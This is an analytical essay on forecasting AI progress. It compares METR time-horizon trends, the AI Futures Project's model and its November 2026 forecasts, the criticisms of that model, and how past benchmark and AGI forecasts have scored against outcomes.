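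Suppose someone thinks AI becomes dangerous at a horizon somewhere between a work-month and a work-year, and treats these values as equally likely:

- a doubling time of 89, 110, 131 or 207 days
- a starting horizon of 17, 40 or 92 hours, which is Astra's value divided by 2.3, unchanged, or multiplied by 2.3
- a threshold of 167, 578 or 2,000 hours, where 578 is the geometric mean of the other two

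That makes 36 combinations, with waits ranging from 77 to 1,417 days. The median wait is 469 days, ending in December 2027, and 28 of the 36 waits end between March 2027 and February 2029. The forecaster would report a 50% chance of crossing the threshold by the end of 2027 and an 86% chance by the end of 2028.

In this example, the threshold is the input most worth investigating, because agreeing on what counts as dangerous would narrow the estimate more than another round of measurements. The standard deviation of the 36 waits, a measure of their spread, is about 303 days. Fixing the threshold at its middle value would cut this to 221 days, compared with 236 for fixing the doubling time at its average and 269 for fixing the starting horizon.

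These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them. Someone who considers the 207-day rate obsolete can drop it, which makes the median date about six weeks earlier and shortens the longest wait to 897 days.

The simulation also treats the inputs as independent, but they aren't. If Astra's measured horizon was too high by chance, the starting value is too high and the fitted trend is too steep. Both errors make the date too early, so drawing the two inputs separately makes the range of dates too narrow.

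### The AI Futures Project's model

All these calculations assume that each doubling takes as long as the one before. If each takes q times as long as the last and the first takes T, then n doublings take

T × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q).

Over two doublings this hardly matters, but over nine it changes the answer by years.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Work-month from 40 hours, first doubling 110 days | Nine doublings, first doubling four months |
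|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 215 days | 25 months |
| The same | 227 days | 36 months |
| 10% longer | 239 days | 54 months |
| 20% longer | 251 days | 83 months |

The AI Futures Project has built a model in which the pace can change. Its forecasts concern three milestones.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company has the first milestone, an *automated coder*, when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) when it would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without it. *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at almost everything, so it could automate all white-collar work.

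The AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that the original model used METR's horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In April, the project had cut the 80% horizon it required from three years of human work to one year, and estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The shorter requirement removes 1.6 doublings, bringing the date forward by six or seven months at those rates.

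AI is still far from meeting a one-year requirement. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A work-year is 500 times as long, or nine doublings away. At a steady four months per doubling, AI would get there in three years, in spring 2029. In April, the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was mid-2028. AI would meet the requirement at about that date if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, although his median also reflects evidence from outside the model.

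The pace can change as AI takes over more of the coding, and it can change much more after the automated coder arrives. Human researchers are then still useful mainly for their *research taste*, their skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Once AI has better taste than the best people, a company has a superhuman AI researcher, which can speed up the work leading to TED-AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also considered simpler methods, such as extrapolating the revenue of frontier AI companies. That revenue was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of today's world output, around the end of 2031. The project gave this method some weight but preferred to extrapolate capabilities, noting that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to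 AGI.

### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the project's forecasts more than any other evidence. Its central estimates are that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up. Together, these imply that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, along with new forecasts. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

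The condition about a slowdown matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
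| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's toy model of a feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

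Five of the six estimates point to 2027, but they aren't independent. Several are based on METR's report or Anthropic's figures, so an error in either would shift more than one date. The latest date comes from employees' self-reports, which probably exaggerate AI's contribution. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if the software feedback loop runs away, which is the point in dispute.

The last row needs the most care to interpret. The AI Futures Model runs many times with different parameter values, and Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the model's estimated probability of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%.

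If the model was broadly right but its parameters were too cautious, those few runs are the best guide. But if the model misrepresents how AI speeds up research, the filter only selected runs that reached the right number for the wrong reason. The authors looked for explanations and called their analysis highly preliminary. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, so the February estimate depends on which observations the filter includes.

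The 1.7 is uncertain too. With the same 80% share, METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up implies that AI's own contribution is between 1.2 and 2.1. If it were near the bottom of that range, the speed-up that the August model needed to account for would have been much smaller.

### Critics and replies

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published nine months before the November update, is the most detailed criticism of the model's structure. It argues that the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters make it hard to understand and more likely to fit noise. METR's simpler alternative has eight. The paper particularly criticizes the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

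The table of nine doublings shows why this can happen. Nobody has measured a year-long horizon, so it is hard to tell from the data whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or 10% more, and over enough doublings the difference grows to decades. A forecast that depends this much on a poorly known number mostly reflects the value assumed for it, though METR accepts that a more complex model can be more accurate and admires the attempt to model AI takeoff in detail.

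The project partly accepted the criticism in August, when it acknowledged weaknesses in relying on time horizons and added evidence from coding productivity and company revenue. Several of the simple extrapolations in the November update also support its case, since they give dates in 2027 or 2028 without using the parameter that METR objected to.

*METR Time Horizons* also argued that the fast trend is temporary. One of the model's authors replied to a similar argument that the uncertainty about the current doubling time already covered this possibility, since his median of 5.5 months was slower than the recent trend. That reply weakened in April, when the project shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4 to 4.5 months. The critics' case has also weakened, because the slowdown they predicted hasn't shown up yet.

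Naam's gap between benchmarks and real research also counts against the model, though he acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned of such a gap. A long required horizon leaves room for some of it. If an automated coder really needs to handle only month-long projects, requiring a one-year horizon allows benchmarks to overstate ability twelvefold. That would cover the threefold or fourfold gap that may remain after allowing for experienced staff, but not the full 33-fold gap.

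The newest criticism concerns the evidence behind the November dates. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. If AI's share is well below 80%, the figure of 1.7 is too high, and so is the growth in research taste that several of the methods extend.

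Outsiders can't settle this from the redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, whose forecast is among the most alarming, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. According to Mother Jones, even most people who worry about extreme risks think those risks are a few years away, not a few months.

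thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The newsletter's author also asks why forecasters needed METR's report to change their minds, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described much of the same acceleration. A forecast that moves by about three years after one report was probably too confident before it, and may be too confident now. The filtered model's median of February 2027 is at least close enough that forecasters won't have to wait long to check it.

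## Checking past forecasts against what happened

People have made dated predictions about AI for years, and many of those dates have passed, though nobody can score a forecast for February 2027 yet. Most of the forecasts we can check are about benchmark scores or time horizons roughly a year ahead. Forecasts of general AI are usually for decades ahead, and hardly any have come due. Success in forecasting benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to forecasting general AI, so the two kinds of forecast need separate scores.

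### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored fairly only if the forecaster settled in advance what would count as the answer, who would measure it and when. Even then, a question can turn out to have no answer. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 forecasters on what would happen in 2025, including whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category in April, so that question was never resolved.

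The next step is to compare the result with the stated range. If a forecaster gives a 20th and an 80th percentile each time, about 60% of results should fall between them in the long run, so one result outside the range proves little. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it also helps to convert the error into doublings, and then into months of progress.

The *Brier score* is a common measure of forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) gives the survey's median probabilities that OpenAI would raise three other risk ratings: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.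 OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, so the median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The largest error concerned weapons, which is uncomfortable, but three questions about one company can't show much about anyone's skill.

### Forecasts about a year ahead

The older benchmark forecasts were mostly too low. Forecasters underestimated progress in contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Their median forecast for mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%.

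Forecasts made in a 2022 tournament failed in a similar way over a longer range. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) had recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts in the field had given it 8.6%.

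By 2025 the forecasts had improved. The table shows how the AI Digest's forecasters did. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which was announced in December 2024.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
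| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks and too high on one. The largest benchmark error was on hacking, where some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny, and some hadn't extrapolated the trend.

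The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting value was out of date, since the companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many forecasters assumed that revenue would at most triple, and tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters took rapid progress seriously, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay.

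The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent test. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked its standing panel for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had even closed, METR published 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's reading of about four hours from METR's chart was higher still.)

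An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, so the median expert had in effect extended METR's original trend. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. The experts erred more by using a slow trend, or by reaching the same number through caution, than by distrusting trends.

### Ho's backtest and Cotra's revised forecast

Extending past trends mechanically has also tended to give low forecasts, because progress sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend to their capability scores up to September 2024, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date because it was the hardest one for the test, just before reasoning models appeared, so a small error is a fairly good result.

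But an error that looks small on their scale can be large in hours. They estimate that the frontier gained 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A forecaster who extended the old rate for a year after the change would have been 0.34 units too low, or about 1.8 doublings of the time horizon by their conversion.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 had the same problem. On 14 January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. She set the median a little above the old trend because recent growth might be faster. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Her post *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative and gave a new guess of over 100 hours.

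No measurement had yet passed 24 hours. Cotra was reacting to how quickly models had got halfway there, and to their results on individual tasks. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

She was right to revise upwards. GPT-6 Astra has since had a reported horizon of about 40 hours, which is 0.7 doublings above her original median and at her 80th percentile. If METR's latest trend of one doubling every 110 days continues from Astra's release, the horizon will be about 85 hours at the end of December. If a model reaches that by then, her January median will have been 1.8 doublings too low. At that rate, this is more than six months of progress, on a forecast made less than a year ahead. Her revised guess would be a little too high. METR changed its tasks in between, so neither comparison is exact.

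Cotra also questions whether horizons will stay meaningful at these lengths. If most month-long software projects are made up of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. A forecast in hours would then be hard to score, because measured horizons could rise sharply without ability improving as much.

She had made ten other forecasts for 2026, in pairs. Each pair had an easier task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the position in mid-August:

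- **Games:** AI had finished a Pokémon game, but it couldn't match a top player at Slay the Spire 2.
- **Event planning:** it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and a wedding was well out of reach.
- **Video:** a coherent four-minute film seemed close, and a festival-quality one hadn't appeared.
- **Game design:** AI could probably make a passable visual novel, but not an excellent one.
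- **Mathematics:** AI had solved every problem in the 2026 Olympiad. It had also proved new results, though perhaps without being able to write a publishable paper about them.

Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she expected, but the number of tasks completed suggests a smaller difference. Her probabilities imply that AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August, it had completed roughly three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones, so her forecasts look well calibrated so far. She chose tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favoured AI, and two AI models did much of the scoring.

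### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027* is the most prominent forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected slower progress, and his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario.

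In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the predicted pace, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, the rise to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

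The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on how such results are combined. The authors averaged by category and got 65%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

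*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to roughly 70–90% in August 2026. But the new grade left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, so the rise doesn't by itself show that events had begun to catch up with the scenario.

The forecast faces a harder test at the end of 2026, when its central run has an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours. If Astra's 80% horizon is seven to ten hours, as the usual ratio to its 50% horizon suggests, the current trend gives only 15 to 21 hours by the end of December. Because the forecast curves upwards, the match with its pace in 2025 was weak evidence that it would hold in 2026. Revenue, however, has been higher than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026, and Reuters reported in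 August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

Bolder individual forecasts have done worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, rates as mostly false. The collection also lists a programmer who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. Such collections are not random samples, since people remember striking claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 in a 2024 essay. That deadline has not passed, and *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard named after the essay, leaves the claim open.

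Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, show a milder version of the same optimism. According to Wesney's *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the site's forecasts in February 2026 were February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for general AI. By late July, they were August 2028 and October 2032. Five months had passed, but the expected wait for weakly general AI had grown from 24 months to 25. The date for general AI, however, had moved nine months earlier.

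### Why experts give later dates

Surveys of experts put general AI much later than most trend-based forecasts do. The table compares some dates with what each forecast requires.

| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
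| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, by the site's own tests | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at almost everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The Institute's panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is much more demanding than automating coding, which explains much of the gap between the panel's date and forecasts of an automated coder. The definition explains less of the gap with Lifland and colleagues' date, which is for an AI that beats top experts at almost everything, because that standard is about as demanding.

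The question's wording still matters. The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, and the panel's distribution reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The question also asks when most panel members will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticized how the Institute had described the answers to an earlier question of this kind, and the Institute corrected its report. Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift survey dates by 10 to 15 years. If it did so here, it could account for about half of the gap of more than 20 years.

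A survey's age also matters. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2023, before reasoning models existed, so its median may be out of date. But the Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026 and got a later date than AI Impacts did. That panel hadn't seen METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which moved Lifland's median by about three years. A similar shift among the experts would close only a small part of the gap.

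The rest seems to come from doubt about extrapolation. The Institute's median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The horizon measured in May was 3.1 hours, and reaching eight would take 1.4 more doublings, or less than ten months even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts' doubt looks excessive on this narrow question, since Astra may have reached eight hours already.

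They could still be right about AGI. According to Epoch AI, an important disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, is over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards general AI. More accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't resolve it. The experts also disagree widely with one another, and a single median hides most of the variation in their forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of that variation came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

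### How little the record says about distant dates

Trends have been a good guide for about a year ahead, as long as the forecaster allowed for a recent change of pace. Even then, forecasts were often off by one or two doublings, and were more often too low than too high. This supports using a trend to plan for the next generation or two of models.

The record of past forecasts gives little support to any date for general AI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and one-year results can't make up for it. In the AI Digest's survey, forecasters who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 scored about as well on their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s.

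In 2021 Kokotajlo published a five-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Two of the errors it mentions were events that happened earlier than he predicted: the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his assessment isn't independent. People also remember this forecast because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

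Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 shows how a careful long-range forecast can fail. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander, who found that the model was about right on spending and the price of computing. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. After one year, this error makes effective compute 2.3 times as large as the model predicted, a difference that could easily be missed among other uncertainties. After five years, effective compute is 65 times as large as predicted.
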